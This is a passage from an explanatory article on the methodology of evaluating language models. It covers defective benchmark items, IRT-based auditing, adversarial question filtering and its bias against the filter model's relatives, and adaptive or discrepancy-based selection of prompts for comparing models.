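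The largest change was on CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level challenges. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Experts reviewed 56 of the challenges and found defects in 21, of which they repaired 19 and dropped two. The model scored 87.5% on the remaining 54. Before any repairs, it had already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with the team's own reference answers and grading. Even with zero on the 14 unreviewed challenges, that would be 66% on all 70, twice the reported figure.

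Most of the gap on CritPt therefore came from grading or from the reference answers. The team could not tell which, because the official answers are not public. It worked out its own answers, with one reviewer per challenge, and reviewers could use AI tools. Anthropic separately obtained a similar result. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

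### How to find defective items

Expert review of a whole benchmark is expensive, so evaluators usually begin with items on which strong models' answers differ from the answer key. Yuan and colleagues flagged an image question if all 12 models failed it, if most models gave the same answer but it differed from the reference, if the answers were widely scattered, or if the software often could not extract an answer. These rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 questions that had survived their earlier filters. Five models from different companies then assessed each flagged question twice, and in the second round each model was given the others' first verdicts. Human experts checked every question that at least three models labeled defective, and confirmed 1,569.

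Only 29% of the flagged questions were defective, so disagreement with the key is a reason to review a question but does not prove an error. A model's stated confidence is another, weaker clue. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 percentage points.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a statistical version of the same idea. The two-parameter IRT formula assumes that stronger models are always more likely to answer correctly. Land and Bikel used a version with two more parameters:

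P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference answer, for instance by guessing, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model does. A sound question should have d close to 1. If the reference answer is wrong, strong models should rarely match it, so d should be close to 0.

Their estimates of d clustered near 0 and 1, which made it hard to rank the most suspicious items. So they fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the results. The score is the average log-likelihood per model with d = 0 minus the average with d = 1. A positive score means agreement with the reference falls as ability rises.

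Suppose 5 of 10 weak models match the reference answer but only 1 of 10 strong models does. With d = 1 the curve cannot fall, so its best fit is 30% for every model, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.61. With d = 0 it can fall from 50% to 10%, which gives an average of −0.51. The score is the difference, 0.10, so the item goes on the list for review.

Land and Bikel applied this test to 114 models and seven benchmarks, some with factual questions and some that ask which of several responses is best. The test flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Among the 200 items with the highest scores, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong label. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

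Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged these labels, and it may make the same mistakes as the models on the panel. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking of items almost unchanged, but that does not rule out errors shared by all the models. The test also flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that Land and Bikel assumed to be correctly labelled. On these six, weak models answered nearly at random, while strong models converged on a plausible wrong option. A wrong reference answer can produce the same pattern, so the models' answers alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

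With few models, the IRT test has little advantage over a simple count of wrong answers. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed the reference answer gave 89% precision in the top 100, against 98% for the IRT test. With 15 models the two methods were about equal, and with seven the simple count was slightly better, at 75% against 71%. The IRT test also cannot use items on which every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel had to inspect by hand the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the reference, although these are among the most suspicious.

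AI systems can also check the questions directly. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The June release addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the initial estimate was not too high, although the notice doesn't include the number of incorrect flags.

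OpenAI used a similar process on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and researchers made the final judgments. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks this way. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

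The two reviews differed most on tests that are so lenient that incomplete code can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Methods that start from failed items tend to miss such faults, because reviewers have no reason to check an item that a model passed. For the same reason, these methods tend to miss wrong reference answers that all the strong models happen to match.

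### What defects do to comparisons

If both models fail every item that has a wrong answer key, the comparison between them changes little. With wrong keys on 10% of items, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9 points. McNemar's test is unaffected because it uses only the items that one model passes and the other fails.

The damage is greater when one model gets credit for a defective item. In the imaginary test of 500 prompts, the newer model won 35 of the discordant items and the older model won 15. Suppose five of those 15 had wrong reference answers, which the older model gave while the newer model answered correctly. Correcting them changes the split to 40 to 10 and raises McNemar's statistic from 8 to 18. The newer model's lead in accuracy grows from 4 percentage points to 6.

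Defects can also favour the newer model. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it got the parameter from the software's later release notes. If an older model had not been trained on those notes, the task would seem excellent for telling the two models apart, but it would be measuring whether they had memorised the notes.

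SWE-Bench Pro must contain many such undeserved passes. The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%), but the engineers counted only 482 tasks that were not broken. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they cannot explain all of these passes. In the other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix.

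Unusually high agreement with wrong answers can be a warning sign. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with the benchmark on 78% of the items they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. That model may have trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Grader errors can create a large score gap between nearly equal models. The table gives scores before and after the corrections by Ansari and colleagues.

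| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points before the corrections and trailed it by 0.3 points afterwards, a difference of one answer in 348. Dropping the 13 defective questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score only to about 30%, so most of the change came from the new grader. Gemini had led largely because it more often wrote its algebra in a form the old grader accepted.

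On CritPt, by contrast, the gap between the same two models grew from 15 points to 33. GPT-5.6-Sol had tools and a higher reasoning setting there, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

How reviewers select questions can also bias a comparison. On HLE-Physics, they removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and the grader may have marked Fable 5 correct on some of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead grew from 2 correct answers on 808 questions to 14 on 464. The selection could explain part of that growth, as could chance, since the team ran the models again.

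Corrections have mostly left overall rankings unchanged. On the full text-only set of Humanity's Last Exam, the seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give scores stayed in the same order, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the corrected items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. For FrontierMath, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that scores rose for all models while rankings remained similar.

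A ranking that stays stable for models with very different scores may not be reliable for two successive versions with similar scores. On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6-Sol by one answer out of 200 before the repairs and trailed it by six out of 196 afterwards. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better. To compare two close models, reviewers need to check the items that only one of them solved, ideally without knowing which model gave which answer. In the imaginary test, they would check the 15 items that only the older model solved as carefully as the 35 that only the newer one solved.

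## Writing new questions that current models fail

An old benchmark may have few hard questions left once reviewers have removed the defective ones, so evaluators also write new questions. They usually select these by adversarial filtering, in which they test each candidate question on one or more existing models, called filter models, and keep only the questions that those models fail.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

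Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the process in detail. The organizers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions. Nature published the work in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each question went through five steps:

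1. An expert wrote a question with a single short answer and added a full solution.
2. The submission website put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the expert's.
3. A short-answer question passed if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right.
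4. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested improvements.
5. The organizers and a group of trained reviewers made the final selection.

The looser rule for multiple-choice questions allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 74% of the time, so a strict rule would reject about that share of the questions that no model could answer without guessing. Allowing one correct answer lowers the share to about a third.

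The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. The organizers published 2,500, roughly one for every 28 attempts, though some attempts may have been revisions of earlier ones. They also kept a private set to check whether developers were tuning their models to the public questions. The $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

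The main reason to filter first is to save experts' time. The organizers expected a review to take three to five minutes, so reviewing each of the roughly 57,000 rejected attempts once would have taken about 2,900 to 4,800 hours. But reviewers did not have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the answer key depended heavily on the question's author. A question with a wrong key passes the filter easily, which helps explain the defects that later reviewers found.

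The filter models still scored above zero on the finished benchmark, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1, partly because a model can fail a question once and solve it the next time. The questions were also hard for Grok 2, which was not a filter model and scored 3.0%. Phan and colleagues warn that small differences near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Some of those differences are also unfair. On the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%. But o1 had already failed every short-answer question once during filtering, and R1 was not used in the filtering. R1's lead therefore does not show that it was the better model.

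### Making whole tasks harder

Another approach is to revise a type of question until models struggle with it. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made a harder replacement for each of the 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best models scored above 90%. They tested each new task on two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept revising or replacing it until both scored below 70%.

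In one of the original tasks, the model must evaluate logical expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer had little effect, because the model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. Kazemi and colleagues then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with factual sentences that the code could not evaluate, such as one naming Ottawa as the capital of Canada.

The threshold applies to a whole task, which usually has 200 questions, so the benchmark keeps questions that the reference models can solve. One unlucky answer also matters much less than when a filter is applied to each question separately. A program can compute the answer key for some tasks, such as sorting words under a changed alphabet, while others, such as choosing the funniest cartoon caption, depend on human judgment.

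All 23 tasks met the same difficulty threshold, but they differ greatly in how well they separate models. The table compares two OpenAI models, the general-purpose GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. Neither was a reference model.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times that fit several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% |
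| Working out the rules of an unfamiliar language | 15.5% | 17.0% |
| Judging what caused an event | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Choosing the funniest caption | 23.0% | 16.0% |

Object counting separates the two models almost perfectly, and causal judgment not at all. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both scored zero on the meeting task, so it cannot distinguish them, even though R1 did much better on several other tasks.

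Overall, o3-mini scored 44.8% and the reference reasoning model 20.2%. These are harmonic means, which give more weight to a model's lowest task scores. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison with the reference models may not be possible, because they made the tasks harder specifically for those models. It is impossible to tell how much of the 25-point gap comes from the way the tasks were built without scores on tasks built another way.

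### Letting a model write the questions

Language models can also write the questions. *AutoBencher* (2024) describes a system that searches for topics on which models do badly. One model proposes topics and writes a few questions about each, and the system measures how often the tested models answer wrongly. It uses the results to choose the next topics, favouring those that are difficult and novel. A topic is novel if models' scores on it differ from what existing benchmarks would predict. The resulting questions produced 22% more model errors than existing benchmarks.

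It is hard for a model to write questions that similar models cannot answer, because it must also supply the correct answers. *AutoBencher* gives the question-writing model information that the tested models do not get, such as an encyclopedia article for a history question or a program that computes the result for a mathematics question. This makes the answer key more reliable than one written from the model's memory, though the model can still misread the article or write an ambiguous question.

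*IDGen* (2024) generates prompts intended to separate strong models from weak ones. It uses two trained models to predict how difficult each prompt is and how well it will do this. To improve quality, it has a language model correct the generated material, but this is a weaker safeguard than an outside source because the correcting model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

Questions written by a model may also favour or handicap other models in its family. In a test of model-written computer science questions, *BenchBench* (2026) found that most model families scored slightly higher on questions from their own family, but Claude and Qwen3 scored lower. A family that writes harder questions would score lower on them even if other models found them just as hard.

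*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese, using conversations that several models helped write. The paper adjusts for the difficulty of each question and the strength of each model. On a ten-point safety scale, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude than on the others, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. The direction of the bias therefore varies between families, and an evaluator has to measure it each time.

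### Why failing the filter model is not enough

A filter keeps prompts that one model fails, whether or not another model solves them, so the result depends on which model is used to filter. The table applies different rules to the imaginary test of 500 prompts, where the newer model alone solved 35 and the older model alone solved 15, assuming that each model would give the same answers again.

| Items kept | Number | Older model's score | Newer model's score |
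|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 88% | 92% |
| Those the older model fails | 60 | 0% | 58% |
| Those the newer model fails | 40 | 38% | 0% |
| Those both models fail | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Those at least one model fails | 75 | 20% | 47% |

Keeping only the questions that the older model fails increases the newer model's lead from 4 points to 58, and keeping only those that the newer model fails puts the older model ahead. If the evaluator keeps only questions that both models fail, the questions can't separate them. Humanity's Last Exam used roughly this last rule, so its questions were of little use for comparing the models used to filter them. They became useful when later models began to solve them. A question that no model will solve for years can't help compare models during that time.

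Keeping the items that at least one filter model fails is much safer for comparing those models with each other. This filter removes only items that both models solved, so all 50 discordant items remain and McNemar's test gives the same result as before filtering.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used this rule with seven models. Of 2,665 questions, it kept the 1,696 that at least one model had answered incorrectly. The models' average score fell from 73.2% to 57.9%. Each model lost the same 969 correct answers, so their ranking did not change.

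Deleting questions removes fewer correct answers from a model that had no part in the selection than from the filter models. Qwen3.8-27B, one such outside model, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the published one, which implies that it had solved about 918 of the 969 deleted questions. If one of the seven filter models had also scored 72.0% on the full set, it would have lost all 969 and fallen to 56.0%. Qwen therefore gained an advantage of about 3 points from being outside the filter. *OpenTWBench* describes the bias for middling models as close to zero because Qwen finished only about one point above the filter models' average. But Qwen had started one point below that average, and 3 points could easily reverse the order of two successive models.

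A filter can also remove both the easiest and the hardest items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared 15 filters, some of which use a panel's average success rate. The mildest of these drops items with a success rate below 5% or above 95%, and the strictest keeps only those between 40% and 60%. Narrow filters kept too few items for an IRT model to predict held-out results better than a simple baseline, so dropping the extremes is useful only if enough items remain.

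### Changed rankings and the penalty for relatives

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic test of how the choice of filter model affects a comparison. It used 18 language models, all far smaller than today's, and four English datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

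Their filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the filter model's numerical representations of the examples rather than its final answers. If enough classifiers predict an example's label correctly, AFLite removes the example as too easy, then repeats the process on what remains. Phang and colleagues used each of the 18 models as the filter in turn and tested all 18 on every filtered set. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

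Stronger filters generally produced harder sets. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters lowered every model's score to about 35% to 45%, just above the 33% expected from guessing. On the full MNLI set, the smallest model had scored 60% and the other 17 between 79% and 91%. The filtered sets were also much smaller, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

The ranking of the models varied with the filter, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order was unstable. Random variation would explain some of this, because models that score near chance should change places often.

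Noise does not explain why models ranked lower when they shared a pretrained model with the filter. Developers often fine-tune one pretrained model into several versions, so a filter and a tested model can have the same origin. Phang and colleagues compared each model's usual rank with its rank under such a filter. Almost every model fell, typically by several places, and none rose, whereas pure noise should have moved some up. The filter also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may have been ambiguity.

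Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a dataset built more like Humanity's Last Exam. People wrote examples while a model tried to answer them, and earned a reward when it failed. In the last two of the three rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. This suggests that the examples were selected because RoBERTa-Large failed them, since a model with no knowledge would score at chance.

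A filter may distort rankings less if it is not one of the models being ranked. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The filter was a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers. The rankings after filtering correlated with the originals at 0.91 to 0.98, though neighbouring models could still have changed places.

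### Tests on recent models

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. The benchmark includes a test in which models judge whether sentences in 30 languages contain a grammatical error. Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences using a web application that showed which of five filter models misjudged each one. A sentence qualified if at least two of the models misjudged it.

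The linguists were paid only for qualifying sentences, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. As a safeguard, each error had to be indisputable under the language's official rules, and the other two linguists checked every sentence without seeing which models had got it wrong. They rejected about 17%. Burkert and colleagues then chose 100 sentences per language, half of them with errors, and favoured those that the most filter models had got wrong.

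The filter models came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues rescored all the models once for each developer, using the sentences that qualified without that developer's filter model. Scores on this test run from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. The best model reached only 0.36.

| Developer left out of the filter | Change in its models' scores relative to the others |
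|---|---|
| Meta | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | +0.07 |
| xAI | +0.07 |
| Google | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | −0.01 |

Some of the filter model's own gain is automatic, because the rescoring removes sentences that qualified only because that model had failed them. But xAI's Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 also gained, although only Grok 4.1 Fast had been a filter model, so related models evidently share some weaknesses. These results suggest that this kind of unfairness can carry over to later versions of a filter model. Kazemi and colleagues had expected the unfairness in BIG-Bench Extra Hard to disappear once newer versions of its reference models came out.

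Google's models showed almost no penalty, even though each linguist had to include at least five sentences that fooled Gemini 3 Flash. One likely reason is that sentences that fooled this model, the strongest of the five, usually fooled the others too, so they would have qualified without it. Gemini 3 Flash still had the fifth-highest score of all configurations tested, which shows that a filter model does not always end up near the bottom.

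Liu and colleagues looked for the opposite effect in *JMedEthicBench*. They kept a harmful question only if at least two of five filter models refused to answer it. Refusing was the desired behaviour, so this selection could have raised the scores of the filter models and related models. They compared 15 models from the same families as the filter models with three from other developers and found no significant difference (p = 0.30).

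That result is weak evidence of fairness. With only three models for comparison, the test could easily miss a real bias. A second analysis put the filter families' advantage between 0.03 and 2.11 points on the ten-point scale. The families' average safety scores also ranged from 5.6 for DeepSeek to 8.8 for Claude. Scores on unfiltered questions would have helped to distinguish the filter's effect from a real difference between the models.

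### Reducing the bias

Evaluators can use filter models from several developers, so that the selection of items depends less on any one model's quirks. Phang and colleagues suggested this but did not test it, and they noted that it would cost more and would not remove the preference for ambiguous examples. The *M-GATE* results show that it helps only partly, since three of the five developers still had a noticeable penalty. Burkert and colleagues also kept the flagship models out of the main filter and used two of them only to break ties. This protects the comparison among the top-ranked models, which is of most interest.

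Evaluators can also leave the filter models out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues advise against using those models to measure how difficult a filtered dataset is. Excluding related models as well would be safer, but this conflicts with using filters from many developers. Humanity's Last Exam used filter models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a ranking without their relatives would omit most of the leading models. To compare an old and a new model from one developer, an evaluator can instead filter with models from other companies. Neither model's own failures are then used to select the questions, though one may share more weaknesses with the filters than the other.

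The evaluator can also keep a random sample of the items that the filter rejects. In the imaginary test, filtering on the older model keeps 60 items and rejects 440, including all 15 that only the older model solved. Scores on the 60 items would not show where the newer model had become worse. A random tenth of the rejected items would contain one or two of these cases on average. If each of these 44 items counts ten times, the combined score estimates each model's accuracy on the original 500 and requires grading only 104. The sample is too small to measure the older model's wins precisely, but it keeps the evaluator from mistaking the 58-point gap on the filtered items for the improvement on the whole test.

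## Searching large pools of prompts for disagreement between models

Evaluators can search existing prompts instead of writing new ones. These prompts can be users' requests, competition problems or questions that a program generates from templates. Running models on thousands of prompts usually costs much less than having people grade the answers, so evaluators search for the few prompts worth grading.

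### Comparing two models' answers

When each question has one short correct answer, an evaluator can search for prompts that separate two models without an answer key. If the models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Models that give the same answer are both right or both wrong, so the question does not separate them in that run. In the imaginary test of 500 prompts, the models agree on the 425 that both get right and disagree on the 50 discordant ones. On the 25 that both get wrong, they may give the same wrong answer or different ones. An evaluator who grades only the disagreements checks between 50 and 75 prompts and still finds every discordant one.

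This doesn't work for essays or explanations, because two good answers almost never match word for word. Maximum discrepancy competition, a method from vision research, instead picks the prompts on which two models' answers differ most. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, applied it to language models. They chose prompts one at a time, always taking the prompt x with the lowest value of

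M(f₁(x), f₂(x)) + λ M(x, S)

Here f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two models' answers, S is the set of prompts already chosen, and M measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The first term favours prompts that the two models answer very differently. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, favours prompts unlike those in S.

Suppose λ is 0.5. Two answers to a request for a poem have a similarity of 0.6, and the request has a similarity of 0.9 to the prompts already chosen, so its total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05. Two answers to a request for a recipe have a similarity of 0.7, but the request has a similarity of only 0.3 to the chosen prompts, so its total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The recipe request is chosen next because its total is lower. When Feng and colleagues left out the diversity term, four of the ten writing prompts they selected were about poetry.

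Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest of their eight models was GPT-4-Turbo. They tested the models on four skills: scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. For each skill, they took 3,000 prompts from existing benchmarks and automatically rewrote them to create a pool of 30,000. They then selected ten prompts for each of the 28 pairs of models, which made 280 comparisons per skill, or 1,120 in all. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers chose the better answer in each comparison or declared a tie. A larger pool would have needed more computing but no more grading. Selecting ten prompts for one pair of models already took 60,000 answers.

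The formula measures only how much two answers differ, so it cannot screen out ties, which waste some of the grading. Very different answers can be equally good, as when two models write different but equally enjoyable stories, or equally bad, as when each model misunderstands the request in its own way.

A measure of overall meaning can also miss real disagreements. It would probably rate the two answers about the circle and its tangent lines as nearly identical, although they ended with different angles. For mathematics, comparing the final answers is safer.

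Feng and colleagues compared their method with random selection, using seven models and mathematics prompts derived from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They treated the models' ranking by GSM8K accuracy as correct. Ten selected prompts per pair of models reproduced this ranking, except that the bottom two models were swapped. Ten random prompts per pair placed OpenChat-3.5 fifth instead of second but kept the other six models in the right order.

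The models' Elo ratings spanned 355 points on the selected prompts and only 81 on the random ones, so the selected prompts gave much more decisive results. But this was an easy test of a ranking method, since the models' accuracies on GSM8K ranged from 11% to 93%. Two successive versions of one model would be much closer.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, used the same idea to compare ten reward models, which score other models' responses. They looked for prompts with two responses on which the reward models' scores differed most:

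discrepancy = |(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|

Reward model A gives the two responses scores A₁ and A₂, and reward model B gives them B₁ and B₂, with each model's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The discrepancy can be large even when both models rank the responses in the same order. If A gives 0.9 and 0.1 while B gives 0.5 and 0.4, the discrepancy is 0.7, although both score the first response higher. If A gives 0.6 and 0.3 while B gives 0.3 and 0.6, they rank the responses in opposite orders, but the discrepancy is only 0.6.

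This flaw seems to have done little harm in practice. From 1,000 prompts with five responses each, Luo, Cao and colleagues selected 450 cases, ten for each pair of reward models, and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better response in each. The reward models agreed with its choice 49.9% of the time on average. Agreement would be close to 50% if the two models in each case nearly always preferred opposite responses, because exactly one of them would then agree with Claude.

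The best reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases and the worst in 24.9%, although the worst had done much better on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark. Luo, Cao and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can overestimate how well a reward model performs on unfamiliar prompts. But the ranking could also have changed because their method tests only the most extreme disagreements, or because one language model made all the judgments.

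### Choosing each item by Fisher information

If many models have already taken a benchmark, their results can guide the choice of items for a new model. Under the IRT formula, an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability and its discrimination is high. Hofmann and colleagues turned this into a procedure they call Fluid Benchmarking:

1. Fit the formula to existing results to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination.
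2. Give the new model an item and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Pick the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, as in some computerized school exams.

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A perfectly matched item with a discrimination of 3 provides 2.25 units of information, so about 45 such items bring the standard error down to 0.1. With a discrimination of 1, each item provides 0.25 units, so the same precision takes 400 items.

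Hofmann and colleagues fitted the formula to results from 102 models on each of six benchmarks. They then tested the procedure on six other models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. The table compares the procedure with the usual accuracy score on randomly chosen items. "Rank error" is the average difference between a model's rank predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another benchmark for the same skill. "Fluctuation" is the total of all the ups and downs in a model's score during training, divided by the net change, so a perfectly steady rise would give about 1.

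| Items used | Rank error, random | Rank error, Fluid | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Much of the improvement in rank error comes from scoring the answers with IRT. With ten random items, replacing accuracy with an IRT ability estimate lowered the rank error from 20.0 to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively lowered it further to 10.1. The reduction in fluctuation depends more on the choice of items. With 500 random items, the IRT estimate fluctuated slightly more than accuracy, while adaptive selection halved the fluctuation.

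Over the last 30% of its training, OLMo2-7B showed no clear gain in accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With 500 items selected by Fluid Benchmarking, its estimated ability kept rising steadily, a result directly relevant to comparing older and newer models. On MMLU, selection also reduced the average number of known mislabelled items in a set of 100 from 0.75 with random sampling to 0.01.

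An evaluator cannot compare the raw accuracy of two models that took different adaptive tests, because an adaptive test keeps giving each model items that it solves about half the time. McNemar's test doesn't apply either, since it needs both models to answer the same items. The evaluator can instead compare the two ability estimates, or give both models one set of items with difficulties midway between those estimates. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents another adaptive method, which estimates accuracy on the whole benchmark and gives valid confidence intervals even though the questions are not a simple random sample.

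*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* also proposes searching for prompts that a model passes about half the time. This is a good way to find one model's limits, but such a prompt may not tell models apart, because every model might pass it half the time.

The main weakness of Fluid Benchmarking affects the strongest models. If none of the models in the original data solved an item, the data cannot show how hard it is, so all such items get practically the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all the earlier ones soon reaches these items, and the procedure then has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the formula regularly with new results. That helps with later models, but the newest model will often still be stronger than any in the data.

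### Items chosen with one model family

Items chosen because they separate one set of models may not separate others. In September 2026, Hu, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* with a method called BSDProbe. They ranked six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by overall accuracy and collected 20 answers from each model to each item. BSDProbe favours items on which the success rate rises sharply at one point in this ranking. It first removes items on which weaker models did clearly better than stronger ones, then draws 100 items with a range of difficulties.

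To measure the result, Hu and colleagues added up the gaps in accuracy between neighbouring models on the 100 items and divided by the sum of the gaps on the full benchmark. A ratio of 2 means the selected items spread the models twice as far apart as the full benchmark does. The table gives the ratios for the Qwen3 models on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and on PopQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge. The mixed group consisted of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models.

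| Benchmark | Random items | Items chosen with Qwen3 | Items chosen with the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.99 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| PopQA | 1.00 | 6.06 | 3.28 |
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.68 | 1.04 |

Items chosen with other models still helped on GPQA and PopQA, but much less than items chosen with Qwen3. On TriviaQA, their advantage almost disappeared. On MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, items chosen with the mixed group gave ratios of 1.35, 1.53 and 1.23, compared with 1.00, 1.09 and 1.12 for random items. The ratio can exceed 1 even for random items because it counts only gaps in the expected direction, so noise tends to raise it. The mixed group was also partly related to Qwen3, since its DeepSeek model was built on an earlier Qwen model.

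Items chosen with other model families mostly ranked the Qwen3 models in their original order, but less so on MATH. There, the rank agreement (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) fell to 0.75 for items chosen with the older Qwen2.5 family and 0.72 for items chosen with the mixed group. With six models, swapping the order of two pairs would give 0.73. Two pairs of Qwen3 models were nearly tied on the full benchmark, with gaps of 0.14 and 0.02 percentage points, so swaps within these pairs could explain the drop.

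A more serious problem is that BSDProbe removes items that contradict the expected ranking. It flagged 56% of GPQA items this way for the Qwen3 models. Some of these items are defective. For example, one question lists the correct answer, 200 mL, twice among its options, and the grader accepts only one of them. Others may be sound questions on which the larger model really is worse. If an evaluator assumes that a new model is better and removes the items on which it does worse, the remaining items cannot test that assumption.

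Hu and colleagues also did not test two successive frontier models. Their smallest Qwen3 model scored 41% on MMLU and the next one 61%, a far larger gap than most updates produce. Their method also requires generating many answers for a big benchmark. Collecting 20 answers from each of six models to each of MMLU's 14,042 questions would take about 1.7 million answers.

### Judging a prompt by its text

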